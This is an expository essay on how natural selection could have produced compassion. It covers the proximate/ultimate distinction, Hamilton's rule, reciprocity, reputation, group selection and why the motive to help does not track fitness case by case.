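# Evolutionary explanations of compassion and how the motive to help relates to fitness

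## Fitness, motives and the meaning of compassion

Compassion is a feeling people have when they witness another's suffering, and it makes them want to help. Since Darwin, biologists and psychologists have asked how natural selection could have produced it. Natural selection favours inherited traits that raise fitness, an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. A compassionate person usually isn't thinking about offspring, and helping can take time, food or safety away from the helper's own family.

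Suppose a woman crossing a railway station finds a small boy she has never met, crying because he has been separated from his parents. She calms him and waits with him until his father arrives, and misses her train. One explanation is that she felt sorry for the boy when she heard him crying and wanted him to stop being afraid. Someone could accept this and still ask why people are affected this way by an unfamiliar child's crying, when a person indifferent to him would have caught the train. The answer to that question has to come from the history of the species, and it may involve things she never thought about, such as the survival of infants in the distant past.

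### Proximate and ultimate explanation

Biologists call the first kind of answer proximate and the second ultimate. Others had drawn the distinction earlier, but an article by the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made it standard. Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire left on the night of 25 August, and he listed four causes, all of which he considered legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, has acquired a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals from the environment. The shortening days had made it ready to migrate. A cold air mass with northerly winds passed over that day. Mayr called the day length and the drop in temperature, which acted on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes. He called the lack of winter food and the inherited disposition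 the ultimate causes, because their history runs through thousands of generations of selection.

Biologists now use "proximate mechanism" for the process in an organism that produces a behaviour, such as a feeling or a neural circuit. An ultimate explanation is an account of why selection favoured the trait. The woman's sorrow for the boy is a proximate mechanism, however noble or deep it may be.

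Mayr thought many disputes about "the cause" of something in biology arose because the two sides were answering different questions. He quoted the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who contrasted the old view that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land with the newer discovery that even the youngest tadpoles, which could not survive on land, will grow legs if fed thyroid gland. The experiment helps explain how legs grow, but not why frogs have a life cycle in which legs normally appear when they do.

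Two years after Mayr's article Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, divided the ground more finely, into four questions:

- **Mechanism:** how does the behaviour work at the moment it happens?
- **Development:** how does it come about in the individual's lifetime?
- **Phylogeny:** how did it arise and change over evolutionary time?
- **Function:** what does it contribute to survival and reproduction?

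Al-Shawaf, in *Levels of Analysis and Explanatory Progress in Psychology*, classes mechanism and development as proximate explanations, and phylogeny and function as ultimate ones. All four kinds of explanation can be true at once. *Why Do We Do What We Do?* gives the example of a baby who cries because she is hungry (mechanism), because babies do not need to learn to cry (development), because all primates have some kind of distress call (phylogeny), and because crying makes her mother feed her more (function). Bergman and Beehner, in *Classic contributions*, credit Tinbergen with sparing the field many fruitless debates by making this compatibility clear.

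The same questions apply to the adult who answers the cry. The mechanism is whatever links the boy's crying to the woman's feeling, and that feeling to her crouching down. A developmental explanation might include her upbringing or years spent looking after younger brothers. On phylogeny, *Compassion* (Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas, 2010) cites observations of chimpanzees and bonobos caring for vulnerable and wounded members of their own species, so this kind of care is probably older than humanity. The candidate functions include caring for helpless young, choosing mates and cooperating with non-relatives.

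Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, object that proximate processes such as learning also influence the direction of evolution. In their example, experience modifies the mating preferences of peahens, and those preferences select for the peacock's tail. They argue that in humans, teaching, imitation and punishment may likewise change which cooperative tendencies selection favours. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, still accept that the distinction between how a trait works and why it evolved has explanatory value. They reject only the belief that an organism's development is irrelevant to its evolution.

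### Fitness and the two meanings of altruism

The word "expected" in the definition of fitness refers to the number of offspring an organism with given traits would leave on average in its environment. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before she has children and her sister later has some, the sister leaves more offspring, but her traits were no fitter than her twin's.

An organism can also affect the reproduction of its relatives, who are more likely than strangers to carry copies of its genes. Inclusive fitness accounts for this. It is the organism's own reproduction, minus the part due to others' help, plus its effects on others' reproduction weighted by relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Suppose a woman has three children, one of whom survived only because the woman's mother helped to feed him. She also enabled her brother to raise two children he would otherwise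 have lost. Her inclusive fitness, counted in children, is (3 − 1) + ½ × 2 = 3. Subtracting one child prevents double counting, because the grandmother's total already includes him as an effect of her help.

Biologists define biological altruism as behaviour that raises another's fitness and lowers the actor's own, whatever the motive. The actor's own fitness here means personal reproduction over a lifetime, so an altruistic act can still raise the actor's inclusive fitness if it helps relatives enough. A favour that the recipient later more than repays is not altruistic in this sense, even if it looked like a sacrifice at the time.

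Psychological altruism, by contrast, is an ultimate desire for another's good, whatever its effect on fitness. A desire is ultimate if a person holds it for its own sake, and instrumental if they hold it as a means to something else. The woman in the station had an ultimate desire if she wanted the boy to be safe for no further reason, and an instrumental one if she wanted him safe so that the people on the platform would admire her.

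Helping can be altruistic in both senses, in either one alone, or in neither.

| Case | Biological altruism | Psychological altruism |
|---|---|---|
| An aunt gives up having children in order to raise her orphaned niece, because she wants the girl to thrive | Yes. The niece's prospects improve and the aunt's own reproduction falls | Yes. She wants the niece's good for its own sake |
| A honeybee worker forages for the colony and helps to raise the queen's young instead of her own | Yes. The queen's reproduction rises and the worker's falls | No. Nothing in the explanation requires a desire for another's good |
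| A father sits up all night with his sick baby, out of love | No. The baby is his own offspring, so his care raises his own fitness | Yes. He wants the baby well for the baby's sake |
| A man takes a lost child back to wealthy parents purely for the reward | No. He gains by it, and so does the child's family | No. The child's safety is his means to the money |

The father is the most instructive of the four, because most people would rightly call him selfless, while an evolutionary biologist would be equally right to say that his act is not biologically altruistic. The woman in the station is harder to classify. Missing a train hardly changes the number of children she can expect to have, and if others hear of her kindness, it may even increase that number. Her act may therefore not be biologically altruistic, but finding out whether it is would not help anyone understand what she wanted.

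In "ultimate explanation", "ultimate" refers to past selection, but in "ultimate desire" it refers to a desire's place among a person's other desires and has nothing to do with evolution. An ultimate desire is part of a proximate mechanism, since it is a state of the person that produces the behaviour. A reader who confuses the two senses could easily take "the ultimate explanation of compassion is reproductive success" to mean that compassionate people ultimately want reproductive success.

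### Compassion and the states around it

Several other people in the station might hear the boy. A commuter finds the crying unbearable and moves to the far end of the platform. He feels personal distress, a self-focused discomfort at another's suffering that leaving can relieve. A pickpocket recognises the boy's panic and notices that everyone nearby is looking the other way. He has empathy, in the sense of sharing or understanding another's emotional state, but no wish to help. A third person is sorry for the boy but looks down on him for his shabby clothes. Goetz and colleagues would call this pity, which combines concern with the judgement that the sufferer is in some way inferior. Compassion is focused on the boy, unlike the commuter's distress, and includes a desire to help, which the pickpocket lacks.

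Writers on compassion use different terms. Darwin, and later the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, used "sympathy" for roughly what Goetz and colleagues mean by compassion. The psychologist Daniel Batson, whose experiments dominate the study of helping motives, uses "empathy" for a family of other-focused feelings that includes compassion and tenderness. Richard Lazarus's definition of compassion is close to that of Goetz and colleagues but includes the words "personal distress". A finding that "empathy" leads to helping may therefore be about concern for the sufferer or about catching the sufferer's mood, and readers can tell which only from the measure the researchers used.

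Compassion is a response to suffering, which differs from both nociception and pain. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of actual or threatened tissue damage, and an organism need not feel it. For example, a person can pull their hand back from a hot pan before feeling anything. Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies such damage, though either can occur without the other. Suffering is broader and includes any state that is bad for the one who feels it, such as fear, grief or loneliness. Writers disagree about its boundary, and some would exclude a brief, mild pain that the person hardly minds. The lost boy is plainly suffering, although he is uninjured and feels no pain. Gilbert (2020), in *Compassion*, remarks that people can care for gardens and treasured objects but speak of compassion only towards beings that can suffer.

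Researchers disagree about whether compassion is an emotion in its own right. Goetz and colleagues describe two views that say it is not. The first is that compassion is just a name for distress caught from another person. If so, a compassionate person's face and body should mirror the sufferer's pain or fear. The second is that compassion is a variant or blend of love and sadness. Studies of words support this second view. When American participants sorted 135 emotion terms into groups, they put "compassion" most often with love, tenderness and caring, while they more often put "pity" and "sympathy" with words for sadness. Yet when people rate their own feelings, "compassionate" and "sympathetic" tend to go together, and "sad" and "heavyhearted" form a separate cluster.

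Word sorting is weak evidence here. It shows how English speakers group words, and they might well group the words for two distinct states together because both states are warm. Goetz and colleagues give more weight to the emotion's other features. They find that compassion responds especially to undeserved suffering, has its own signals in touch, posture and voice, and involves a bodily response that prepares a person to approach. They conclude that it is a distinct emotion. Darwin separated it from love with a simpler argument, that a mother may passionately love her sleeping infant but can hardly be feeling sympathy for it.

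Gilbert, a clinical psychologist who founded a therapy based on compassion, classes compassion as a motive. He defines it as sensitivity to suffering, including one's own, with a commitment to relieve and prevent it. He thinks it rests on an ancient rule that evolved in the care of offspring, "if there is a signal of distress or need, then try to alleviate it", and that human reasoning and self-awareness were added late. He is wary of defining compassion by a list of ingredients. A review he cites found five across Buddhist and Western definitions: recognising suffering, understanding that it is universal, feeling for the sufferer, tolerating one's own discomfort, and acting or wanting to act. No existing definition explicitly included all five, and Gilbert doubts that every compassionate act needs them all.

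Goetz and colleagues and Gilbert would differ over a nurse who feels nothing in particular at the end of a double shift but still gets up to ease a patient's pain. By the definition of Goetz and colleagues, she is not feeling compassion at that moment. Gilbert's definition allows for compassion in which people override what they feel. This difference matters less for an evolutionary account, because both definitions begin with a sign of suffering and end with an effort to relieve it, and selection would have had to link the two. The feeling matters as one way the body might link them.

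### From "selection favoured it" to "she wanted something"

The benefit that explains why a trait evolved need not be a goal of the creature that has it. The warbler's ancestors survived because they left before the insects ran out, but the bird leaves in response to day length and cold air, not out of concern about winter. Similarly, a newborn does not cry in order to have descendants one day. Selection favoured compassion because it benefited compassionate individuals or their relatives. People often infer from this that the woman in the station was really after some benefit for herself, perhaps without knowing it, but that inference confuses the benefit that explains her compassion with her motive for helping.

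Mayr wrote that an individual can act purposefully but a historical process cannot, which helps show where the mistake lies. When evolutionary biologists ask "why?", they mean "how come?", but it is easy to hear "what for?" instead. People who hear it that way look for someone who had the purpose, and the only candidate is the helper. Some specialists also mix up the two kinds of explanation. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) criticise parts of the evolutionary literature on human behaviour for conflating them, particularly work on cooperation.

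People also make the opposite mistake of reasoning that selection cannot have produced compassion because compassion is sincere and involves sacrifice. Goetz and colleagues report that many early readers of evolutionary theory doubted for these reasons that concern for others could have been selected, while Darwin thought sympathy was the strongest of the evolved human instincts. A sincere wish to help is part of the psychological mechanism behind helping, and many different histories of selection could have produced it.

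Evolutionary hypotheses still make predictions about psychology. Al-Shawaf argues that researchers test a claim about function mainly through what it predicts about mechanism. If disgust evolved to reduce infection, for example, the things that disgust people everywhere should be carriers of disease, and they are. Likewise, if compassion evolved in the care of helpless young, infant faces and cries should be especially good at arousing it. Such predictions concern what triggers the feeling and what it leads people to do, so they do not justify attributing a hidden aim to the helper. The woman may have had one, such as looking good or stopping a noise that upset her. Whether people ever help purely for another's sake is an old dispute, and only evidence about their motives can help resolve it.

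## How natural selection can favour helping those in distress

Suppose a gene makes its carriers slightly more likely to feed a hungry companion. Each carrier gives up some food, and the companion benefits whether or not he has the gene himself. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, worked out what follows if individuals meet at random and nothing else connects them. He calls someone who pays a cost c to give another a benefit b a cooperator, and someone who accepts benefits but gives none a defector. Both b and c are amounts of fitness. In a population of N individuals, of whom i are cooperators, the average payoffs are:

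- **Cooperator:** b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c
- **Defector:** bi/(N − 1)

A defector earns c + b/(N − 1) more than a cooperator, whatever the mix of the two in the population. He doesn't give up c by helping, and he has one more cooperator among his companions, because a cooperator can't be her own companion. Selection therefore removes cooperators from any mixed population, even though everyone does better when all cooperate. If b is 4 and c is 1, members average 3 each in a population of cooperators and 0 in a population of defectors.

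A gene for helping can spread if the benefits go mostly to others who carry it, or if enough of the benefits return to the helper. McCullough and Pedersen call a gain to the helper's own reproduction a direct fitness benefit and a gain through relatives an indirect one. Goetz and colleagues draw on both kinds of benefit when they argue that compassion evolved because it protected vulnerable offspring, because people preferred compassionate mates, and because it made cooperation with non-relatives possible. All three explanations could be true, since one feeling can increase fitness in several ways, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

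### Dependent young and other relatives

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane once remarked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. A brother has one chance in two of sharing any particular gene with him through common descent, and a first cousin has one chance in eight. A gene that makes people take risks for their relatives can therefore spread through the relatives they save, even if some of the rescuers drown. Biologists call the condition for this Hamilton's rule:

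**r × b > c**

Here r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b is the fitness the recipient gains and c is the fitness the helper loses. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, gave an equivalent form of the rule, in which the relative must gain more than 1/r units of fitness for every unit the helper loses. The relative must therefore gain more than two units if a full sibling, four if a niece and eight if a first cousin. With exactly two brothers in the river, Haldane's gene would only break even. The same arithmetic limits selfishness. Someone who takes food worth 4 units of fitness to her brother has to gain at least 2 from it herself, or the gene behind the theft loses more copies than it gains.

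Hamilton wrote that an individual "will seem to value his neighbours' fitness against his own" according to how closely they are related. The word "seem" matters because an animal can follow this rule without estimating relatedness. It only needs to respond to something that usually goes with relatedness, such as being in the nest. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after their own hatch, but drive them away by the end of the first week. Hamilton pointed out that this is roughly when chicks begin to wander into neighbouring territories. Before then, a gull that feeds any chick in front of it will nearly always feed its own. He also cited earlier work by Watson and Lashley on two tropical terns. Noddies, which nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young, while sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn within about four days. Hamilton admitted that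 some observations fitted badly, including the eagerness of emperor penguins to foster another chick after losing their own.

Care of one's own children is the simplest case, because both the benefit and the harm affect the parent's reproduction. Suppose a mother nurses her feverish baby. Her care raises the baby's chance of surviving by 0.2, but it exhausts her and so lowers the number of later children she can expect to raise by 0.05. On balance, she can expect to raise 0.15 more children. Any gene of hers that contributed to the care is as likely to be in this baby as in a later one, so the expected number of copies of that gene also rises.

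Goetz and colleagues think compassion began with the care of infants. Human infants are more dependent than those of any other mammal, and ancestors who responded to their distress would have raised more of them. On this view, compassion is the emotional part of a caregiving system that also includes a strong response to infant faces and cries and a readiness to hold and soothe. As evidence, they cite remote, pre-industrial societies in which people comfort others with similar kinds of touch, skin contact and vocal sounds, whether or not they are related.

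Goetz and colleagues' argument about parental care is the best supported of their three. A neglected infant dies, so care greatly improves the parent's fitness, and the parent gains even if nobody returns the help. However, most of the evidence, including the behaviour of other apes, is about caregiving, and a parent could feed and protect a child out of attachment or habit without having a separate emotion that responds to suffering. The inference from caregiving to compassion therefore depends on Goetz and colleagues' case for treating compassion as a distinct emotion.

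Relatedness also seems to affect how adults treat one another. In studies that Goetz and colleagues review, people reported feeling closer to nearer relatives and were more likely to feel compassion for them and help them. Darwin had noticed the same partiality and used it to object to Adam Smith's theory that sympathy comes from memories of one's own pain. If Smith were right, Darwin argued, the sight of suffering would affect people equally whoever the sufferer was, but a loved one's suffering affects them far more.

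### Repeated exchange

Hamilton's rule does not explain why helping a non-relative would be favoured. Trivers (1971) offered an explanation, which he called reciprocal altruism. As Stevens and Duque (2016) explain, a favour can set the helper back at first and still raise her fitness over the long run, provided that the recipient gains more than the helper loses and later helps her in turn.

How likely must another meeting be? Suppose two people can each help the other in every round, and after each round there is a chance w that they will meet again. They can then expect 1/(1 − w) rounds in all. If both always help, each can expect a total of (b − c)/(1 − w). Now suppose one of them never helps, while the other plays tit-for-tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did last. The one who never helps collects b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is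 the better policy if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to:

**w × b > c**

The chance of another round takes the place that relatedness has in Hamilton's rule.

In tit-for-tat, a single mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. Nowak describes a more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, which always returns help and overlooks a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, where c is the fitness the helper loses and b is the fitness the recipient gains. This strategy forgives a third of refusals if b is 1.5 times c, and three quarters if b is 4 times c, since the players would then lose much more by ending the relationship.

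Meeting the condition does not guarantee that reciprocity will evolve. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) studied players who remember only the previous round. Each strategy consists of four chances of helping, one for each possible outcome of that round. The game had no end, and in one analysis the recipient gained ten times what the helper lost, so the condition was easily met. The researchers took 6,561 populations, each with a different strategy, evenly spaced across the range of possibilities, and calculated how selection would first change each one. Selection lowered all four chances in 3,269 populations, about half, and raised all four in only 1,424. These populations are not a sample of real ones, so the proportions do not measure how often reciprocity evolved in nature, but they show that a population of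 reciprocators may be stable and still be hard to reach from other strategies.

Evidence from animals is harder to collect, but Stevens and Duque describe flycatchers that helped only those pairs that had helped them before. Repayment is familiar in humans, but it is hard to tell how much of it depends on evolved feelings and how much on people working out what is good for them.

### Why need matters

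A meal helps a starving person more than a well-fed one. Suppose giving a meal away lowers a well-fed person's fitness by 1 unit, and receiving it raises fitness by 1.5 units for another well-fed person and by 4 for a starving one. The table compares gifts to a full sibling with gifts to a non-relative whom the giver has a 0.3 chance of dealing with again.

| Recipient | Value of the meal | Value × r or w | More than the cost of 1? |
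|---|---|---|---|
| Fed sibling (r = 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.75 | No |
| Starving sibling (r = 0.5) | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Fed non-relative (w = 0.3) | 1.5 | 0.45 | No |
| Starving non-relative (w = 0.3) | 4 | 1.2 | Yes |

Selection favours giving only when the recipient is starving. Relatedness and the chance of another interaction are the same whether or not the recipient is in need, so a person who always or never gave to her brother would do worse than one who gave only when he needed it. A first cousin would have to be more desperate than a brother, because a relatedness of ⅛ times a benefit of 4 is only 0.5, which is less than the giver loses.

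Crying, trembling and visible weakness are signs that help may be of great benefit. A person who is moved by these signs will tend to help when the benefit, b, is large, without having to calculate it. Trivers gave sympathy a similar role. In a passage that Goetz and colleagues quote, he wrote that "the greater the potential benefit to the recipient, the greater the sympathy", and he expected this to hold even for strangers and people one dislikes. In his account, sympathy works alongside liking, gratitude, anger and guilt. Sympathy prompts a person to begin helping, gratitude prompts the recipient to repay, and anger and guilt deal with failures to repay.

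The calculation is less secure for the non-relative than for the sibling. The 4 in the last row is the value of the returned meal to the giver, so she gains from the exchange only if her neighbour returns the meal when she is the one starving. If the meal comes when she has plenty, it is worth 1.5 to her, and 0.3 × 1.5 is less than the cost of giving. Reciprocity works rather like insurance between people whose needs rise and fall at different times.

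Severe need can reduce the chance that help will be repaid. A starving man may die, or remain too weak to hunt for anyone else. If the chance of another round falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the gift is worth only 0.8 to the giver and selection acts against giving it. This matters less between relatives, because a brother who survives can pass on the shared genes without ever returning the favour. Reciprocity therefore explains compassion for someone in temporary trouble better than compassion for a permanently disabled companion.

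The helper's own condition matters too. If she is as hungry as her brother, the meal is worth 4 to her as well, and half of 4 is less than the 4 she would lose by giving it away. Goetz and colleagues therefore expect people to feel more compassion when they believe they can cope with the situation, and more distress when they believe they can't. No study had tested that link directly when their review appeared in 2010, so they relied on related findings, for example that people who are good at regulating their emotions tend to report compassion where others report distress.

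### Reputation, partners and mates

Helping someone who can never return the favour may still benefit the helper if other people are watching. In what Nowak calls indirect reciprocity, third parties who have seen or heard of the kindness help the helper later. This can support cooperation only if the chance q of knowing another person's reputation is greater than c/b. For the meal in the table, q must exceed two thirds if the recipient is well fed and one quarter if he is starving.

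*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment that Milinski and Wedekind ran with eight groups of ten Swiss students. In each of six rounds, a student could pay 2 francs to give another student 4. The students played under pseudonyms and knew that the person they helped would never be able to repay them. Donors could see all the recipient's earlier choices. In seven of the eight groups, students who received money had on average been more generous in the past than those who received nothing.

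Later experiments tested whether people excuse a refusal that seems justified. Milinski and his colleagues secretly instructed one player in each group never to help anyone. When other players refused to help that person, the rest of the group penalised them almost as often as if they had refused someone deserving. In this setting, the safest way to keep a good reputation was to help regardless of whether the recipient deserved it. Milinski suggests that people don't consider whether a refusal was justified because they rarely know enough about the long chain of earlier encounters to judge it.

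These experiments show that generosity can benefit the giver, but they are weaker evidence that compassion evolved because of that benefit. Semmann and colleagues gave students two names, only one of which carried over into a game where reputation mattered. The students contributed much more to a common pool under that name. People can evidently calculate how generous to be, so anyone looking for a partner to rely on in hard times would want to know whether a kind act came from calculation or from a lasting disposition. Goetz and colleagues suggest that the visible signs of compassion help people find trustworthy partners.

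Kind people also benefit when others choose partners for their kindness. Suppose ten people in a camp are looking for someone to hunt with, and all of them have seen one woman share food with an injured man. If several of them prefer her as a partner, she can choose the best hunter, and she may gain many times what she gave even if the injured man never returns the favour. Milinski uses the term "competitive altruism" for cases where helpers compete for the attention of other altruists or of mates.

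Goetz and colleagues support this part of their case with studies of friendship. Children with more empathy and compassion have richer networks of friends, and agreeable adolescents have more friends and are better accepted by their peers. These findings are correlations, though, and having friends may itself make children kinder. The studies also measure popularity, which is only an indirect indicator of reproductive success. The general idea that compassion helps non-relatives cooperate has good theoretical support, and its individual steps have a fair amount of experimental support. But nobody has measured how much this effect added to fitness in ancestral conditions.

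The argument about mates is similar. Helping puts a compassionate man at some disadvantage, but he gains if others notice and women prefer him as a father for their children. The women also gain if he turns out to be an attentive parent, and the same reasoning applies with the sexes reversed. Compassionate people would then leave more descendants, and the inherited part of their disposition would spread.

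Goetz and colleagues cite a survey in which young people in different cultures ranked kindness or character as the most desirable quality in a mate, and a speed-dating study in which personal warmth was associated with later romantic interest for both sexes. Compassionate people are also more likely to have a secure attachment style, which predicts better parenting. But Goetz and colleagues call it an "untested assumption" that compassionate partners are more faithful and more likely to stay in long relationships. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, since a partner's kindness to strangers does little for a family he abandons. Also, the evidence consists of preferences and first impressions, and kindness is broader than compassion. Goetz and colleagues conclude from this indirect evidence that people probably did prefer compassionate mates. They may be right, but this is the weakest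 of the three arguments because nobody has shown that the preference led to more surviving children.

### Competition between groups

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that natural selection would have strengthened sympathy because the communities with the most sympathetic members "would flourish best, and rear the greatest number of offspring". Members of such a tribe would warn and defend one another, and the tribe would displace its rivals. But he recognised that within a single tribe, the man readiest to die for his comrades would often leave no children to inherit his character, and he doubted that sympathetic parents would raise more children than selfish ones. He suggested that people first learned to help because help usually brought help in return, and that the love of praise and the dread of blame then encouraged helping much more strongly. These suggestions anticipate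 later theories of reciprocity and reputation, although Darwin also thought that habits followed for many generations probably become hereditary, which biologists no longer believe.

Groups of helpers may outgrow other groups fast enough to make up for the helpers' losses within each group, depending on the numbers. *The Evolution of Altruism* (Gildenhuys, 2003) gives an example from *Unto Others*, a 1998 book by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. Two groups have 100 members each. Altruists make up 20% of one and 80% of the other. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10, and each altruist gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide 5 units of benefit, spread over the other members of the group.

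| | Group with few altruists | Group with many altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of an altruist | 9.96 | 12.99 |
| Fitness of a non-altruist | 11.01 | 14.04 |
| Size after reproduction | 1,080 | 1,320 |
| Share of altruists afterwards | 18.4% | 78.7% |

The share of altruists falls within both groups but rises from 50% to 51.6% in the whole population, because the group with more altruists grows faster. For the process to continue, the groups have to mix and then divide unevenly again. Nowak describes another model in which groups that reach a certain size split in two and another group dies out to make room. If selection is weak and splitting is rare, altruism can spread when b/c is greater than 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. With 20 groups of up to 40 people, the recipient must gain more than three times what the helper loses. Gifts to the starving,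 but not to the well fed, would meet this condition.

Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about what such models mean. Sober and Wilson hold that group selection is the real cause, and that kin selection and reciprocity are versions of it. Gildenhuys objects that their calculation includes no value for the fitness of a group, only the fitness of altruists and non-altruists in each setting. A review of *Unto Others* in the London Review of Books argues more generally that the same process can usually be described as competition between groups, between individuals in different social surroundings, or between genes, and that no one description is uniquely correct. In the example above, on average 67.7% of an altruist's companions are altruists, compared with 32.3% of a non-altruist's. If relatedness means the difference between these figures, as it does in modern versions of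 inclusive fitness theory, then r is about 0.354, and r × b is 0.354 × 5, or about 1.77, which is more than the cost of 1. Hamilton's rule therefore gives the same answer as the group calculation, and many other group models can be translated in the same way. Under either description, the outcome depends on how unevenly helpers were distributed among early human groups, which cannot be worked out from the mathematics.

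Competition between groups would also favour sympathy limited to one's own group, because helping a wounded member of one's tribe strengthens the tribe, while helping a wounded enemy strengthens a rival. Darwin accepted this, remarking that social instincts never extend to every member of a species.

### Norms that reward helpers

People also pass on rules about helping, reward those who follow them and punish those who break them. In a common experiment that Milinski describes, four players can each put €1 into a shared pool or keep it. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four, so a player gets back only 50 cents of every euro she puts in. Contributions usually start high and soon collapse. If players may pay €1 to take €3 from someone else, they mostly punish those who kept their money, and contributions stay high. A selfish player now does better by contributing,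 because a single punishment costs her €3, far more than the 50 cents she saves by keeping her euro.

This moves part of the problem to the punishers, who make a sacrifice for a benefit that everyone shares. Milinski reports that the losses from punishing usually cancel out the gains from cooperation, and that people earn a reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them. Sober and Wilson reply that enforcing a rule often takes a much smaller sacrifice than following it. For example, a few words of disapproval may be enough to make a hunter share a carcass. Selection against the enforcers is then weak, and once a group has effective rules, each member gains by following them.

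Norms of this kind could have changed human nature over many generations. If a community shunned those who ignored a neighbour's distress, people who felt compassion readily would have followed the rule with little effort, while the callous would have lost food, allies and perhaps mates. Researchers call this process gene-culture coevolution, because a tradition changes which genes do well and those genes may make the tradition easier to keep. In the accounts that Goetz and colleagues describe, compassion acts as an inner motive and reward for following cooperative norms. The supporting evidence is that people in many cultures go to considerable lengths to punish those who do not cooperate. This shows that such norms are widespread today, but not how old they are or whether they have altered the inherited basis of compassion.

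A community can also reward or punish almost any conduct, including cruelty to outsiders, so norms alone do not explain why seeing suffering moves people. Care of the young explains this better. Norms of looking after the injured could then have built on the response parents already had to a crying child.

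## Why the motive to help does not track fitness case by case

In the calculations above, whether giving food raises the giver's inclusive fitness depends on relatedness, the chance of another meeting and how hungry each person is. A parent who picks up a crying child does not calculate any of these. Compassion does not follow fitness exactly, because people also feel it when helping does not raise their inclusive fitness. They comfort strangers' children whom they never expect to see again, and some adopt a stranger's child. People also leave tips in cities they will never revisit and drive injured birds to the vet.

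### Executing adaptations

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argue that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped earlier carriers to reproduce. It produces behaviour in response to particular conditions, and the animal has no mechanism for checking whether a given act will lead to more descendants. One of their examples is a woman salting her eggs. In their view, it is a mistake to ask how the salt increases her fitness. She adds it because she likes salt, and she likes salt because of how much human bodies needed and how much people could find when the taste evolved.

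Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, criticise biologists who expect animals to behave adaptively in their present circumstances and treat each behaviour as an attempt to do so. An animal inherits its genes at conception, so the conditions it meets afterwards cannot have shaped them. If its behaviour still serves its fitness, that is because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism producing the behaviour.

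In a stable environment, an animal that executes adaptations would behave almost the same as one that pursues fitness. If conditions changed, the animal pursuing fitness would adjust, while the one executing adaptations would keep responding to the old cues. This difference answers critics who might say that executing adaptations is simply how organisms maximise fitness, much as following instructions is how a chess program wins.

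Tooby and Cosmides (1989), in *Evolutionary psychologists need to distinguish between the evolutionary process, ancestral selection pressures*, illustrate this with an imaginary species of fig wasp. Each pair of wasps spends its whole adult life sealed inside a single fig. If one dies, the other can no longer reproduce, so selection favours wasps that look after their mates as carefully as themselves. An adult never meets any other wasp, so even indiscriminate help always goes to its mate. If researchers put unrelated wasps together in a laboratory, the wasps would be perfectly altruistic towards strangers, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that they had refuted the theory of selfish genes.

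Tooby and Cosmides were answering psychologists who had drawn a similar conclusion from human subjects' generosity to anonymous strangers. The wasp example shows that help for strangers in a laboratory is compatible with selection for something much narrower. Human ancestors plainly didn't live like the wasps. They met cheats, rivals and enemies, so selection must have favoured some ability to discriminate, though it is harder to say how much.

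### Motivational autonomy

The primatologist Frans de Waal (2007) wrote in *With a Little Help from a Friend* that "once evolved, behavior often assumes motivational autonomy", meaning that the motive operates independently of the function that shaped it. His example is sex. Sexual behaviour evolved because it leads to reproduction, but animals, as far as anyone knows, are unaware of the connection, so they must have sex without offspring in mind, as humans do much of the time. He argues that helping is similar because repayment usually comes so long afterwards, if at all, that an animal could hardly connect it with the original favour.

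De Waal describes an arthritic old chimpanzee called Peony who struggled to reach a climbing frame where others were grooming. An unrelated younger female put both hands on her behind and pushed her up. Helping is sometimes far more dangerous. Chimpanzees cannot swim, and in one zoo an adult male drowned while trying to save an infant that had fallen into the moat. If he acted because he expected repayment, he must have had long-term plans and enough confidence in them to enter deep water. De Waal thinks a strong emotion is a more likely explanation.

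Humans, unlike other animals, know that sex leads to reproduction, but this knowledge does little to change their desire for sex. Couples who use contraception understand the function of sex and still want it without reproduction. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, point out that men are also attracted to women who are on birth control and cannot conceive. Similarly, someone who has learned Hamilton's rule may still want to help a stranger.

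De Waal calls the motive to help only "relatively autonomous". He expects sensitivity to others' needs to direct help roughly where theories of kin selection and reciprocity predict. Selection limits how far a motive can stray from those predictions on average, but single acts can still depart from them.

### The helper's decision problem

Why didn't selection produce a motive to help only when helping increases fitness? Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, call the task of deciding when to help "the helper's decision problem". The right answer depends on many variables, including relatedness, how likely the help is to be reciprocated, and whether others reward helpers or punish those who refuse. Some of these depend on further variables. For example, the likelihood of reciprocation may depend on whether anyone enforces it.

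To calculate how helping the lost boy would affect her fitness, the woman in the railway station would have needed to know whether he was a distant cousin, whether she would meet his parents again and they could return the favour, and how much her prospects would improve if other people on the platform saw her and told their friends. She would also have needed to convert a missed train into a loss of expected children. She couldn't observe most of these quantities, and several depended on events that hadn't happened yet. Even with all the figures, she would have had to combine them quickly, while the boy was still crying.

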